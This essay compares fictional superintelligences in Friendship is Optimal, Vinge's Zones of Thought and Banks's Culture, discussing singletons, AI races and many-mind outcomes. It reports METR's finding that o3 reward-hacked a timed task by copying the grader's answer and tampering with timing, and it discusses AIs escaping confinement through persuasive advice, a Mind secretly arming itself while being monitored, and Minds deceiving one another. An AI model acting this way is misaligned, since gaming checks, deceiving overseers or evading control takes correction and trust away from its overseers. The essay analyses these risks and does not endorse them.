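Hanna's side of the argument concerns timing. She can launch now with a goal that is roughly right, or wait and improve it while others catch up. Suppose a launch today has a 60 per cent chance of turning out tolerably, and another year of work would raise that to 80. Suppose also that there is a 40 per cent chance of somebody else launching during the year, and that a stranger's AI has only a 10 per cent chance of turning out tolerably. The overall chance if she waits is

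0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52,

which is worse than 0.6, so she should launch. If the risk of being overtaken were only 20 per cent, waiting would come to 0.66 and she should wait. The numbers are made up. But anybody who distrusts the other builders can do the same sum, and each person who decides to hurry raises the risk for the rest. A race like this can end with a launch that every participant thinks premature.

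Both parts depend on a large first-mover lead. Hanna calculates as if only the first launch matters. If a second AI could appear a year later and still compete, being overtaken would be less disastrous and she could take more care. CelestAI can stop her rivals only because she meets them while they are weak and because so much of what they know comes from Hanna. Deleting the copies and recruiting the experts may be enough when the whole field depends on one person's research, but it wouldn't be if ten companies had each worked out the method themselves.

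If CelestAI faced an equal, the same fixed goal might even lead her to make peace. An optimizer that cares only about how many values it satisfies should prefer half a galaxy to a war that could leave it with nothing. CelestAI never has to make that choice on Earth, because Iceman puts AI development in his world about thirty years ahead of ours and gives her a head start on everyone else. She might have to make it in space if some distant species had built its own optimizer, but the story ends with no sign of one.

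### Heaven or horror

Readers have never agreed on whether this is a happy ending. It is easy to argue that it is, because nobody in Equestria falls ill or grows old, physical pain is minor, and a machine that understands each person completely spends its time making that person's life better. People can still be unhappy, but CelestAI works to reduce their unhappiness, and she will let people die if they ask to and she is convinced that death would satisfy their values. Iceman wrote the story partly to draw attention to AI safety, but TV Tropes reports that some readers needed to be told it was cosmic horror and not wish-fulfilment. On LessWrong, Steven Bukal, who thought the story "really great", had advised Iceman to try it on My Little Pony fans from outside the site, to find the ideas that needed more explanation.

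Later writers have used the setting to continue the argument. In *Caelum Est Conterrens*, by Chatoyance, a middle-aged woman called Síofra loves the game and has to decide whether she trusts its ruler enough to emigrate. Early on, the game pronounces her unusual name correctly, and two commenters reacted differently to those lines. Speven Dillberg found them creepy and admitted to still being affected by Iceman's original. Listic saw no problem, reasoning that a player who starts a game has already agreed to go along with whatever it does.

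In TV Tropes' summary, Defoloce's *Always Say No* follows Greg, a former US Army soldier who refuses to upload and lives in a largely emptied America. CelestAI enlists him to reach people who are now willing to upload but can't get to a centre. His refusal hinders her very little, because he spends his time helping her collect the others.

The inhabitants CelestAI creates herself raise a different worry. Before David uploads, his girlfriend in the game, Butterscotch, is a character that CelestAI runs. Afterwards, CelestAI gives her a mind of her own and removes the constant bullying by other ponies from her history. Butterscotch is now a person, but one CelestAI designed to suit David. A post called *Friendship is Optimal*, on a forum for another science fiction setting, the Eldraeverse, calls it "really horrifying" that a superintelligence would create thinking beings as instruments for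 satisfying other thinking beings. Its writer reads the story as a lesson in how little has to go wrong when people accidentally make a god, and has no patience with readers who worry that an uploaded mind is only a copy of someone who has died. If those readers are right, CelestAI has killed everyone who agreed to upload.

Even if a reader settles that question in CelestAI's favour, approves of her manners, and thinks Butterscotch lucky to exist, it is hard to see how they could call the ending good without disregarding the aliens, as CelestAI does. The ending may still be better than what the smile plague would have brought, which Hanna estimated was the likely alternative.

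### Iceman's second thoughts

In November 2023, eleven years after the story appeared, its author, Iceman, argued that people should stop treating it as a forecast. *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023) points out that the AI that had arrived looked nothing like CelestAI. Models such as GPT predict the next word based on their training data, and image generators clean up noise until it resembles theirs. Iceman found nothing in either like "an argmax operation over a utility function", a step that scores the available options against a goal and takes the best, and he saw no machinery for generating and comparing plans. He was also cross that so few people had noticed, and asked what use all the training in rationality was if nobody registers that a prediction has failed.

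Iceman's example, taken from Yudkowsky's essays known as the Sequences, was an AI that wanted to make everyone smile. It sees pictures of smiling people and crudely concludes that smiles are what they want. Iceman rightly said that language models don't usually make that kind of mistake. Zack M. Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* includes a stronger optimistic argument. Training on data has hit targets as narrow as fluent English, so there is no obvious reason why it couldn't also produce a system that acts like a good person. The usual reply is that good behaviour in familiar situations doesn't show what a system would do in unfamiliar ones.

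But the smile machine is only a minor villain. CelestAI understands human morality perfectly well but doesn't act on it. A model can understand what people mean without having the goal of doing it.

The best reply to Iceman came on LessWrong, in an exchange on the page *All of iceman's Comments + Replies*. Iceman had written that deep learning, the technique behind current AI, didn't look as if it would "FOOM", the forum's word for an intelligence explosion. A commenter answered that Iceman had lost track of when the explosion was due. It couldn't begin until AI systems could develop their own software without close help from a skilled programmer, and they couldn't do that yet. If so, both sides should have expected no explosion in 2023, and its absence didn't refute either of them.

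Elsewhere in the comments, Iceman appealed to a norm from computer security that anyone who claims a system has a flaw must produce a working attack or drop the claim. Another commenter, niplav, pointed out that cryptographers held a conference on defences against quantum computers in 2006, when the best demonstration of quantum computing to date was factoring 15 into 3 and 5. It was reasonable for them to start that early, because a norm that works for sorting bug reports is a poor guide to dangers that take longer to prepare for than to arrive.

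Some of the 2023 description is now out of date. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for completing tasks, and use them as agents that act over many steps. These models write out possible approaches, test them and abandon the ones that fail, so they compare plans even though nobody has written a utility function into the code. By 2026 such agents were writing much of the code at some of the companies that make them, though people still set the direction, so the condition in that reply to Iceman is much closer to being met.

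They have also shown that a system can understand what people want without caring about it. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, described a case in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a faster version of a small program. The model took the correct answer from the software that was grading it and interfered with the timing. When METR asked o3 whether a user would want behaviour like this, it said no. This is CelestAI's kind of failure rather than the smile machine's, because o3 could tell what a user would want and still did something else. But cheating on a timed test is far smaller in scale than CelestAI's plan, which spans galaxies, and o3 had no goal that outlasted the task.

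In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that nobody needs to build an AI that pursues long-term goals as hard as it can. He is responding to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that an AI with even slightly wrong goals would be fatal. Carlsmith grants that a small flaw may be fatal in a system of that kind. Hanna didn't need to build CelestAI that way either, at least for the contract she had signed, which only called for an AI to run an online game.

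## Vinge's Zones of Thought: many superintelligences kept apart by physics

CelestAI spreads from galaxy to galaxy without meeting a machine as capable as she is. In Vernor Vinge's Zones of Thought novels, however, superintelligences keep appearing in the Milky Way, and normally none of them rules the others. Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, popularised the word "Singularity" for the moment when something more intelligent than any human comes into existence and the future becomes impossible for us to follow. He expected it within decades. He changed the laws of physics in the novels so that he could write about human traders and starships in a galaxy where it had already happened many times.

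### Four zones

In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge (1992) divides the galaxy into four concentric zones. The physics of each zone limits how intelligent anything inside it can be and how fast it can travel. Better engineering can't overcome these limits. A brilliant computer from the outer galaxy becomes stupid, or stops working, when a ship carries it inwards.

Even human intelligence is impossible in the Unthinking Depths, at the galactic core. Pham Nuwen, a human trader, once joined a fleet that headed inwards to look for advanced aliens. After 250 light-years it reached the edge of the Depths, and the ships stopped transmitting one after another. Pham estimates that his own crew had fallen to an IQ of about 60 by then. He remembers fiddling with the life support, which probably killed them.

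Earth lies in the next region out, the Slow Zone. Human-level minds and ordinary computers work there, but nothing travels faster than light, and the best trading ships reach about a third of that speed. In the Beyond, ships and messages can travel faster than light, and automation improves farther out. Hundreds of millions of worlds trade and argue there over a network called the Known Net. According to SFE's *Vinge, Vernor*, AIs in the Beyond can already be superhuman. In the novel, though, anyone building a truly superhuman mind must go to the outermost zone, the Transcend. Vinge states the same rule in Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, an interview from about the time of the third book.

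The boundaries between zones drift. Ships that work near the bottom of the Beyond carry slower-than-light engines and equipment for freezing their crews, in case the Slow Zone rises and strands them.

### Why no Power rules the rest

The side with better computers wins almost any war or commercial contest in the Beyond, so ambitious races keep migrating outwards. In the Transcend, they can build devices more intelligent than themselves or turn into something more intelligent, and the resulting beings are called Powers. The change can be so fast that it destroys the people who started it.

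A Power rarely keeps talking to lesser beings for more than five or ten years. On Relay, a communications hub in the Beyond, the staff call one Power, a customer of theirs, "Old One" because they have known it for eleven years. Nobody is sure what happens to the others, which may lose interest, turn into something different or die. Ravna Bergsndot, a human librarian on Relay, favours the simple explanation that intelligence brings change. Animals change only as fast as evolution lets them, and races like ours take a few thousand years to reach the limits of their zone. A Power changes so quickly that lesser beings soon can't deal with it at all.

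If she is right, the usual argument for a first-mover lead fails in the Transcend. Intelligence explosions happen there repeatedly, and each one puts a newborn Power far ahead of the race that made it. But the Power doesn't use its lead to found an empire, because its goals soon change. Omohundro, by contrast, argued that an advanced AI would also protect its goals from change, since it can expect to achieve less of what it wants now if it later wants something different. Vinge's galaxy depends on most Powers not protecting their goals this way, but he never explains why they don't.

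Old One describes a struggle among the Powers that is subtler than war, and adds that cooperation is normally worth a great deal. Most Powers leave the Beyond alone because they have better uses for their time. There is no balance of power, since no alliance stands ready to punish a Power that attacks the others, and such an alliance is unnecessary as long as every Power moves on.

This depends heavily on *every* Power moving on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten Powers appear each year and each stays involved with its neighbours for ten years. About a hundred are then involved at any time, and none has long to subdue the rest. Now add one that never loses interest. After a thousand years, about ten thousand others have come and gone, and it has had all that time to prepare for the hundred or so still involved.

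### The Blight

The Blight is a Power that doesn't move on. It begins as a set of instructions in an archive that has been abandoned for perhaps five billion years on a dead planet just inside the Transcend. Humans from a young civilisation called Straumli Realm find the archive and hope to learn a few profitable secrets before selling its location. They bring their own computers and intend to be careful. But they follow the archive's instructions, and within about a year the network they build contains a mind that lies to them through their own cameras and mail.

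Blueshell, an alien trader, explains to Pham why caution wasn't enough. In the lower parts of the Beyond, a remote laboratory is enough protection because nothing that runs there is much cleverer than the people watching it. But a recipe for a Transcendent device can only be examined properly by running it in the Transcend, where it may be cleverer than its examiners.

Vinge tells part of the Blight's birth from its own point of view. It ruled once before, until something reduced it to nothing, and it intends to rule again, this time permanently. Two ships leave the planet just before it reaches full strength. The Blight discovers that the armed one is carrying something from the archive and breaks into the ship's computers to stop the escape. This ruins the ship's jump to faster-than-light travel, and the Blight can't prevent the explosion that follows. It works out only afterwards that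 the lost cargo might have made it stronger but was more likely a poison. The other ship, a freighter full of children in frozen sleep, gets away almost unnoticed.

It then takes over Straumli Realm and spreads through the upper Beyond, where people become parts of it. Blueshell had noticed officials on Straum behaving as if they were somebody's fingers. According to SFE, it absorbs or destroys millions of civilisations. When the expansion slows, the panic on the Net dies down because people believe that such creatures have natural limits. Old One had believed this too, and had assumed that this one could never kill another Power. But the Blight kills Old One, and in the same attack it destroys Relay with a few grams of self-copying matter that it has been smuggling in for weeks.

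Later in the book, a military corporation called Sandor Arbitration Intelligence posts an analysis headed *The Blight's goal at the Bottom*. By then the Blight has murdered at least three Powers, but its stability worries Sandor more. Other creatures almost as strong have appeared before but did not last. The analysts write that "in some ways it is less than a Power." The Blight shows no sign of developing, so it may never lose interest in controlling the upper Beyond.

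This is a bid to become a singleton, made billions of years too late to be a first mover. The bidder is dangerous to its neighbours because it is less of a mind than they are. Its advantages are surprise, knowledge left over from its previous life, and a purpose that doesn't change. Its fixed purpose makes it much more like CelestAI than Old One.

The zones limit even the Blight. Sandor expects its fleet to perform worse as it descends, although it should still be stronger than anything else that can get there in time. The Blight could have become a singleton at the top of the galaxy without being able to run much at the bottom, where its one natural enemy is hiding.

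### Countermeasure

The archive held a defence as well as the Blight. Sandor guesses that somebody defeated the Blight long ago, destroyed every known copy of its recipe, and scattered copies of a cure in case one had been missed. The Straumli expedition woke both. The cure, which the characters call Countermeasure, wasn't on the ship that blew up. It left on the freighter, which landed on Tines World, close to the Slow Zone, where no Power would think of going. (The Tines are aliens whose individual minds each consist of a small pack of doglike animals.)

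Ravna, Pham and two alien traders race the Blight's fleet to the planet. Before it died, Old One had stored what Pham would need in his mind. He activates Countermeasure, and the boundary of the Slow Zone surges outwards across thousands of light-years, far enough to engulf the Blight. This destroys the Blight, because a superintelligence can't exist in the Slow Zone. Pham also dies, and the fleet is left moving slowly between the stars, some light-years short of its target.

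Everybody else in the region is now in the Slow Zone too. Ravna had expected to cover the 21,000 light-years from Relay to Tines World in about thirty days. At a third of the speed of light, the same journey takes more than sixty thousand years. Any ship caught between stars is lost unless it has slow engines and a way to freeze its crew. Worlds that run on automation from higher zones suddenly lose it, with no hope of spare parts. EBSCO's article on the novel concludes that the galaxy is saved, though a substantial piece of high civilisation is set back for some time. This understates the harm, since one man suddenly ruined many worlds without asking any of them.

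The best defence of Pham's action is that the Blight's victory would have been permanent, because it meant to leave no neighbours who could correct it or take in its refugees. Survivors in the Slow Zone can at least rebuild, and they remain separate peoples with their own aims. This defence assumes that the Blight would have won, as its record suggests, and that the surge ended the threat, which is less certain. In SFE's account of the sequel, *The Children of the Sky* (2011), the threat persists, and the offspring of the Straumli scientists try to prepare the Tines to resist it.

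Many independent powers survive in the galaxy because superintelligence becomes impossible across a huge part of it. The other Powers don't join forces against the Blight, and none of them beats it in a fight. The dying Old One helps only by leaving a message in a human's head.

The ending also raises the awkward possibility that somebody made the Zones. In his 1998 replies to commentators, Vinge remarked that people might mistake a superintelligence for a force of nature, and gave the Zones as an example. If somebody did make them, the galaxy may have had a ruler all along, one that enforces a single rule about how well minds may think in each zone and otherwise leaves everyone alone. Bostrom's definition of a singleton allows for one that unobtrusive. Countermeasure supports the idea a little, because it shows that somebody once knew how to move a boundary. But moving a boundary is a much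 smaller feat than making one, and one might expect an attentive ruler to have dealt with the Blight sooner. Vinge's remark was also an aside in a long list of speculations, so it is weak evidence.

### What the Slow Zone costs

The second novel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), takes place entirely in the Slow Zone, about thirty thousand years before the first. No machine can become superintelligent there, so its inhabitants are safe from anything like the Blight. They don't know that the Zone protects them, or that it limits their technology.

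*So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know* (2011), a review of the book, lists some of the limits. People live for about five hundred years, but they travel between the stars at less than the speed of light, and their software is so old that "programmer-archaeologist" is a profession. They have never achieved true AI. In his 1998 replies, Vinge says that technical progress in the Slow Zone levels off within a few hundred years and that people there look back on our time as the "era of failed dreams". Civilisations rise, reach the same limit and collapse.

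They also have tyrants. One of the two human fleets in the book belongs to the Emergents, who infect people with a disease that makes them obsessed with a single task and indifferent to everything else. The Emergents enslave people this way because their computers aren't good enough to do some jobs. Pham, who appears in this book too, has dreamed for centuries of an empire that would unite human space and end the cycle of collapse. He sees that this slavery might make it possible, and he is tempted before he decides against it. The Slow Zone prevents rule by a superintelligence, and its distances make an interstellar empire very hard to hold together, but it does little to protect people from a tyrant on their own ship.

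### A "magical assumption"

Vinge needed the zones because he liked stories on a grand scale and wanted them to be scientifically respectable, but had come to believe that the two didn't fit together. He told Blaschke in a 2003 interview for the magazine *Strange Horizons* that interstellar empires, or even interplanetary ones, now looked like events of a post-human era. He found this sad, since neither he nor his readers were post-human. A writer could get round the problem by having an enormous disaster set technology back. Vinge used the zones instead, which he called "a very tunable restriction on progress".

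Vinge explained the device again to Lightspeed, describing it as a "magical assumption" that superhuman intelligence is impossible in certain parts of the galaxy. He then added a zone with faster-than-light ships and no superintelligence, and one where nobody can think. The zones let him have several kinds of science fiction in one universe at the same time, rather than one after another as technology improved. In *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (2009), McCauley raised the zones and asked why we don't see advanced aliens everywhere. Vinge said that the notion was "just a fiction to make these stories possible" and that he had no idea of the real answer.

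So nobody should read the novels as his prediction that many superintelligences would coexist. The zones don't even explain why there are many Powers. They keep superintelligence out of the places where the human characters live, and they would do that equally well if the Transcend had one ruler. There are many Powers because each soon turns to other things, which is a separate assumption, and one that Vinge never defended outside the fiction as he did the zones. (It is useful to a novelist, who needs somebody for the Blight to threaten.)

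### One mind or many in the 1993 essay

A year after *A Fire Upon the Deep* came out, Vinge gave his actual forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and that an intelligence explosion would follow. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from AI, from computer networks that "wake up" along with their users, from close links between people and computers, or from biology.

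He thought that nobody could prevent this, because every advance in automation offers such a large economic or military advantage that outlawing it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. In his fiction, the zones impose the ban on superintelligence that he thought no government could enforce, and nobody can break it without leaving for the Transcend.

Vinge also did not think that people could keep a superintelligence confined. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One of their days would feel like about 2,700 years to the prisoner, which is long enough to think of "helpful advice" that leads to release. He expected rules like Asimov's to fail too, because any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and competitors would build the less restricted kind.

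Vinge doesn't say in the essay whether there would be one superintelligence or many. He usually writes of superhuman "entities" in the plural, and he assumes many builders in his argument from competition. But many builders can produce a single winner, as in *Friendship is Optimal*, and a network that woke up might be one mind from the start.

He also gives a reason to doubt that "one or many" is the right question. He argues that our idea of a separate self comes from having minds that can exchange only a little information through speech and writing. Superhuman minds could share thoughts far faster, and copy and merge parts of themselves. In *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, Vinge (1996) describes a worldwide system with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, whose identities keep changing. Large minds form to work on a hard problem and later break up into smaller ones. He compares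 them to bacteria, which swap genes so freely that even the losers contribute to later solutions.

The number of such minds could change within a day. Defining polarity by power helps here, because one can still ask whether the system ever acts against some of its parts and whether those parts could stop it, though Vinge doesn't answer either question. He describes losers who go on taking part, which sounds more like a market than a dictatorship, but the Blight also keeps its losers and puts them to work.

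By 1998 Vinge was discussing the possibilities without choosing among them. In his replies to commentators, he thought Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, had made several good points in arguing that a dominant AI might never appear. He also imagined two states racing to build a superintelligence, each convinced that whoever got there first would win for good, and taking bigger and bigger risks in the final hours. He thought such a race might cause human extinction.

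Vinge also joined a discussion of his ideas on the Extropians email list, where one of the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) has him saying that the form of the post-human environment is "not at all specified or restricted". His best guess was that superintelligence would arrive very suddenly, spread across many small connected systems. His second guess was that there would be no Singularity because people would never learn to manage complicated software, which is more or less the world of *A Deepness in the Sky*. Robin Hanson, who had hoped for a definite theory to criticise, gave up in exasperation. Near the end, Mitchell Porter joked that he had settled the open questions by flipping a coin, and that Nick Bostrom's "singleton thesis" had turned out to be correct.

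## Banks's Culture: many Minds with shared values

In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, humans and superintelligences travel on the same ships, whereas Vinge changed the laws of physics in his fiction to keep them apart. The Culture is a civilisation of about thirty trillion people spread across the galaxy, with no money, laws or capital city, and superintelligences do nearly all its work. Banks published ten books about it between 1987 and 2012, and their admirers include several technology executives.

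The Culture calls its superintelligences Minds. Each one counts as a person, with its own name, tastes and friends. A Mind runs each large starship, and another usually sits at the hub of each Orbital, a ring-shaped habitat about three million kilometres across where up to fifty billion people can live. In *A few notes on The Culture* (1994), his essay explaining the setting, Banks describes the status of humans aboard a starship as somewhere between "passengers, pets and parasites". The biggest ships, General Systems Vehicles, carry millions of humans, and each holds everything the Culture knows and can do anything the Culture can.

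Banks never fully explains how so many Minds came to exist. The Culture began about nine thousand years before the novels, when ships and habitats belonging to seven or eight humanoid species formed a loose alliance against the states and companies they had grown out of. They developed AI at about the same time. *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, Joseph Norman's doctoral thesis on the series, quotes a passage from *Look to Windward* (2000) in which AIs begin to design their own successors, sometimes without their makers' knowledge. Building a Mind is not especially hard for anyone who can build an AI.

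That explains well enough why there are many Minds, since many builders will succeed at something easy. But it doesn't explain why the earliest Minds let others be created, whereas CelestAI destroyed every rival she could find. Banks gives two reasons, one about space and one about what an intelligent machine would want.

### Why empires fail in space

On a planet, a state can surround a rebel town, starve it and retake it with its factories intact. A ship or space habitat must supply nearly all its own needs to survive, so a siege achieves little, and a mobile habitat can leave. Its rulers could still destroy it, since vacuum surrounds it, but they would lose whatever it produced and might provoke more rebellion. Banks says a government that kills a hundred rebels will face two or three hundred by the end of the day. Inside each habitat, he expects people to learn to share, because they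 rely on one another and their machines to stay alive. He calls the result "socialism within, anarchy without".

Banks thinks the break with the old states is the point where the Culture's history could most easily have gone differently, and he assumes that the states won at earlier points like it. But the opportunity to break away keeps recurring, and the rebels need to win only once.

This depends on the odds staying roughly the same. If each uprising has a 5 per cent chance of success, the rulers have less than an 8 per cent chance of still being in power after fifty uprisings. But if they learn from each victory, so that every uprising is half as likely to succeed as the one before, they have about a 90 per cent chance of never losing, however many uprisings follow. A ruler who could watch everybody might do better still. Banks's point can also be turned against the Culture, which has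 to defeat every would-be emperor to stay free, because a single permanent defeat would end its freedom.

The argument also weakens if one side has much better weapons. Banks's rulers hesitate to destroy a habitat because they want what it produces. A ruler whose factories need no human labour, like the Culture's, wants nothing from the inhabitants. Banks attributes the growth in rebel numbers to human nature, and even then makes an exception for the most dedicated tyrannies. Against a ruthless machine with an overwhelming fleet, the rebels would have little protection except being hard to find and catch.

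In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), the Culture fights the Idirans, an expansionist religious empire, and hiding helps it a good deal. In *Why the Culture Wins*, the philosopher Joseph Heath quotes a passage about the start of the war, when the Culture retreats, moving or abandoning its Orbitals, while the Idirans tie themselves down holding territory. The Culture uses this time to build a war fleet. Retreat would have helped much less against an enemy it could never hope to match.

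Banks's essay contains a counterexample. A Culture citizen who wants to be a god is free to take a starship and look for a backward planet to rule. But Contact, the branch of the Culture that deals with other civilisations, may follow him and stop him from hurting anyone. Space is as big for him as it was for the Culture's founders, but that doesn't help him because his pursuers have better ships.

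So distance mostly protects those who are nearly equal to their pursuers. The Culture's large ships are nearly equal, which supports the argument better than the economics of sieges does. Norman cites a line in *Surface Detail* (2010) that any General Systems Vehicle could rebuild the whole Culture from scratch. An aspiring dictator would have to capture or destroy every one of them, because any that escaped could start again. The anarchist writer William Gillis finds this side of Banks convincing. In *A Few Notes On The Culture & Anarchism*, a post on his blog Human Iterations, he expects any civilisation that moves into space to give up central authority very quickly.

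### Would a machine get bored?

Banks's other argument is about von Neumann machines, which build copies of themselves and could in principle turn the whole universe into copies. Banks asks, "where is the fun in that?" He argues that interest comes from the unknown, and a universe that is the same everywhere leaves nothing to find out. He thinks an AI would find the idea mad and, worse, boring. He suspects that only humans find these machines frightening, because we half understand obsession.

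This describes a Mind well, but Banks shouldn't extend it to "any self-respecting AI", as his own essay shows. A few paragraphs earlier, he explains that the Culture's AIs design new AIs to want to live, to want experience and understanding, and to enjoy their own thoughts. Minds find uniformity dull because other Minds made them that way. A machine whose only goal was to make copies would have no reason to tire of making them, just as CelestAI has no reason to tire of ponies.

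Even curiosity may not be enough to make a machine safe. Omohundro's point about acquiring resources applies to curiosity as much as to any other goal, and a curious machine could use the energy of every star in the galaxy to run telescopes and experiments. It would leave an inhabited planet alone only while it found the inhabitants more interesting than whatever it could build from them. The Minds restrain themselves partly because they like people. Banks also suggests that the design of an AI's software might make it more willing to help the civilisation it came from.

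A single exception could also undo the good behaviour of all the rest. Suppose that 999 AIs in a thousand don't want to copy themselves, and the other one doubles its numbers every year. After ten years, its copies outnumber all the others combined. Banks accepts that this happens occasionally, probably by accident. He doesn't expect it to last, because wiser and more versatile beings will step in, adjust the software a little "and make friends".

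In *Surface Detail*, a part of Contact called Restoria, nicknamed Pest Control, specialises in this. It is fighting an outbreak of self-copying matter among the millions of ancient factories that orbit a gas giant. The outbreak is a manageable nuisance because Restoria has been there for a long time and has the Culture's technology. But a supposedly friendly civilisation encourages the outbreak as a distraction while it secretly uses other factories there to build a war fleet.

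With Restoria on duty, boredom hardly matters. A new replicator fails because powerful minds already occupy the galaxy and don't want to become raw material. The first superintelligence in an empty galaxy would have nobody to stop it, so the Culture's founders were lucky in their first Minds, or in their neighbours. (Banks says that the galaxy was fairly quiet at the time, but several other mature civilisations were already there.)

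### The conspiracy in *Excession*

*Excession* (1996) best shows how Minds restrain one another, because some of them plot to start a war. A black sphere that seems to be older than the universe appears in a remote region, and every attempt to examine it fails. An unelected committee of Minds, the Interesting Times Gang, takes charge. HiLobrow's *Best 1996 Adventures (9)* describes it as an informal group that handles problems utterly outside the Culture's experience.

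The plotters, some of whom belong to the Gang, care more about the Affront than about the sphere. The Affront are an expanding species who torture their subjects, and one another, for pleasure. The Culture has left them alone because most of it won't fight a war just to reform a neighbour. The plotters want to give it an excuse to fight. They use the sphere as bait and let the Affront capture a store of mothballed Culture warships with the help of a traitorous Culture ship, the *Attitude Adjuster*. Emboldened by their new fleet, the Affront declare war and set out to claim the sphere.

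According to Kirkus Reviews, some Minds come to suspect that others are conspiring, without knowing why. They have no police to call. Two Minds outside the mainstream, the *Shoot Them Later* and the *Serious Callers Only*, compare notes in private messages and worry about whom to trust. The warship *Killing Time* attacks the stolen fleet alone. The *Attitude Adjuster* destroys itself, overcome by what it has done.

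The *Sleeper Service* is a General Systems Vehicle that left the main body of the Culture forty years earlier, apparently to pursue an odd hobby of arranging people in suspended animation into scenes from famous battles. The other Minds have a ship follow it as a precaution. When the *Sleeper Service* heads for the sphere, it escapes that ship by turning its spare mass into engine and, according to TV Tropes, reaching around 230,000 times the speed of light. It then releases about eighty thousand warships that it has built in secret, all under its control. The sphere responds with a wave of destructive energy. The *Sleeper Service* transmits a copy of its mind into the sphere, the wave stops, and the sphere disappears. The short war ends soon afterwards.

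Neither side can give the other orders, so the plotters deceive their opponents, and their opponents expose or fight them. This division of power among Minds does some good, since other Minds oppose the plot and help to contain its results. But they are too late to save the one human who lived at the warship store, whom the Affront kill.

The Minds' monitoring of one another is much less reassuring. The *Sleeper Service* built a fleet large enough to win a war while another ship was following it to make sure it did no such thing. If it had wanted an empire, the Culture would have found out far too late. The Culture was safe because this Mind, despite its peculiar hobby, still shared the Culture's values. SelfAwarePatterns (2026), a blog, concludes that the Minds are as fallible, petty and emotional as the biological characters, only on a larger scale. If so, the Culture can't rely entirely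 on their good character either.

The book also shows how Minds punish a ship that breaks their rules. The *Grey Area* reads people's thoughts without permission, mostly to find those guilty of atrocities, whom it then torments. Other Minds find this disgusting, so they call the ship by an obscene nickname and avoid it, but it carries on. Gillis, writing on Human Iterations, considers it the most despised ship in the Culture's history. Shunning works only on a Mind that wants the good opinion of others, because it takes away none of the ship's power. Special Circumstances, the branch of Contact that does its secret and dirty work, also ignores the shunning when that is convenient, and gives the *Grey Area* the job of carrying a diplomat to the *Sleeper Service*.

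The shunning and the conspiracy are awkwardly connected. Norman quotes a passage from *The Player of Games* (1988) that makes the contents of a Mind as private as those of a human brain. The disgust at the *Grey Area* helps uphold this rule, which prevents a thought police but also allows a Mind to plan a war for years without anyone looking inside and finding out.

### Is the Culture a singleton?

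Bostrom lists two kinds of singleton that have no ruler, and one is a self-enforcing moral code, which rewards those who follow it. The Culture works much like this. A Mind in good standing gets company and help. A human who renounces the Culture loses its technology, and Contact supervises the move to a new home. Banks says that the few AIs that turn out with serious personality problems can choose redesign, a lesser role or supervised exile.

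But most Minds never need persuading, because their designers gave them the right values. Each generation of Minds designs the next to suit its own preferences. The Culture therefore also resembles the other rulerless form, in which advanced minds converge on the same basic values, except that its Minds don't have to converge on their own.

The code also has to coordinate the whole society, and in daily life it probably does. Trillions of people get along without courts or taxes, and nobody goes hungry. It works less well for the largest decisions. Before the Idiran war, ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority declared itself neutral, and the majority let it go. Many members of this Peace faction never returned, and Banks counts millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals still outside. Liberal states tolerate a lot of dissent, but they don't usually let a province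 leave in wartime with its ships. The Minds of *Excession* also disagree about whether to fight the Affront, and the losing side starts the war anyway.

The definition concerns what an agency *can* do, so it matters whether the majority could have forced the Peace faction to stay, even if it was too decent to try. Perhaps it could have, but it would have had to subdue millions of ships, many of them as capable as its own, while the Idirans were attacking. Banks never shows the Culture doing anything comparable to its own members.

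It is also hard to say who belongs to the Culture. Fal 'Ngeestra, a Culture citizen in *Consider Phlebas* with a rare gift for solving hard problems, concludes that "it just fades away at the edges". Under Bostrom's broad idea of an agency, shared values might still make the Peace faction part of the Culture. But then a single agency would have both fought the war and refused to fight it, which stretches the word "agency" too far. The Culture is close to being a singleton when little is at stake, but not when it makes the decisions for which people most want one.

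The case is much easier for the galaxy as a whole. Banks gives it a few dozen major spacefaring civilisations, and several can resist the Culture or ignore it. Much of *Consider Phlebas* takes place on a planet protected by the Dra'Azon, beings so advanced that neither the Culture nor the Idirans dare force their way in. According to an appendix to the novel, the Homomda, an older species at about the Culture's level, helped the Idirans for a while because they thought the Culture was growing too strong. Their policy was to prevent any one group from dominating the galaxy. This is an ordinary balance of power, and neither Vinge's Powers nor the machines in the earlier stories have anything like it. The war between the Culture and the Idirans caused 851.4 billion casualties, a figure Heath takes from the book. A singleton has to be able to prevent external threats of that kind. Whatever sent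 the black sphere leaves after judging that the local civilisations aren't ready for further contact, and the Culture has no say in this.

The galaxy might not stay divided, though. Heath argues that once technology has solved the practical problems of running a society, cultures compete only on how well they spread, and that the Culture spreads best. Contact interferes in weaker societies to help the side that shares its values. The Culture's members see this as charity, but to outsiders it looks like a culture reproducing itself. Heath compares the Culture to the Borg, the machine-people in *Star Trek* who absorb everyone they meet, except that Banks gets his readers to sympathise with the Culture. If this continued until every major power held the same values, the galaxy would become Bostrom's singleton by convergence without anyone having conquered it.

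Norman replies that Banks thought this outcome neither likely nor desirable. Banks's essay supports him, since Contact is supposed to help other civilisations develop in their own way and avoid turning them into small copies of the Culture. As Heath would point out, stated intentions are weak evidence here. Contact's limited power is a better reason for doubt, since it mostly transforms societies far weaker than the Culture and can't do the same to the Homomda. The oldest powers also tend to leave ordinary space, which the novels call Subliming, and new ones take their place.

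### Rulers nobody can remove

For most human characters, the balance between civilisations matters less than the Mind that runs their home. In Banks's argument, space protects habitats from one another, but it does not protect the people inside them from their own Mind. If a Mind controls the air, the doors and the engines, its passengers are in the same position as the besieged town on a planet. Banks more or less concedes this in the essay, where he says that a starship's unity limits what its passengers can usefully vote on, and that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when guests suggest a detour.

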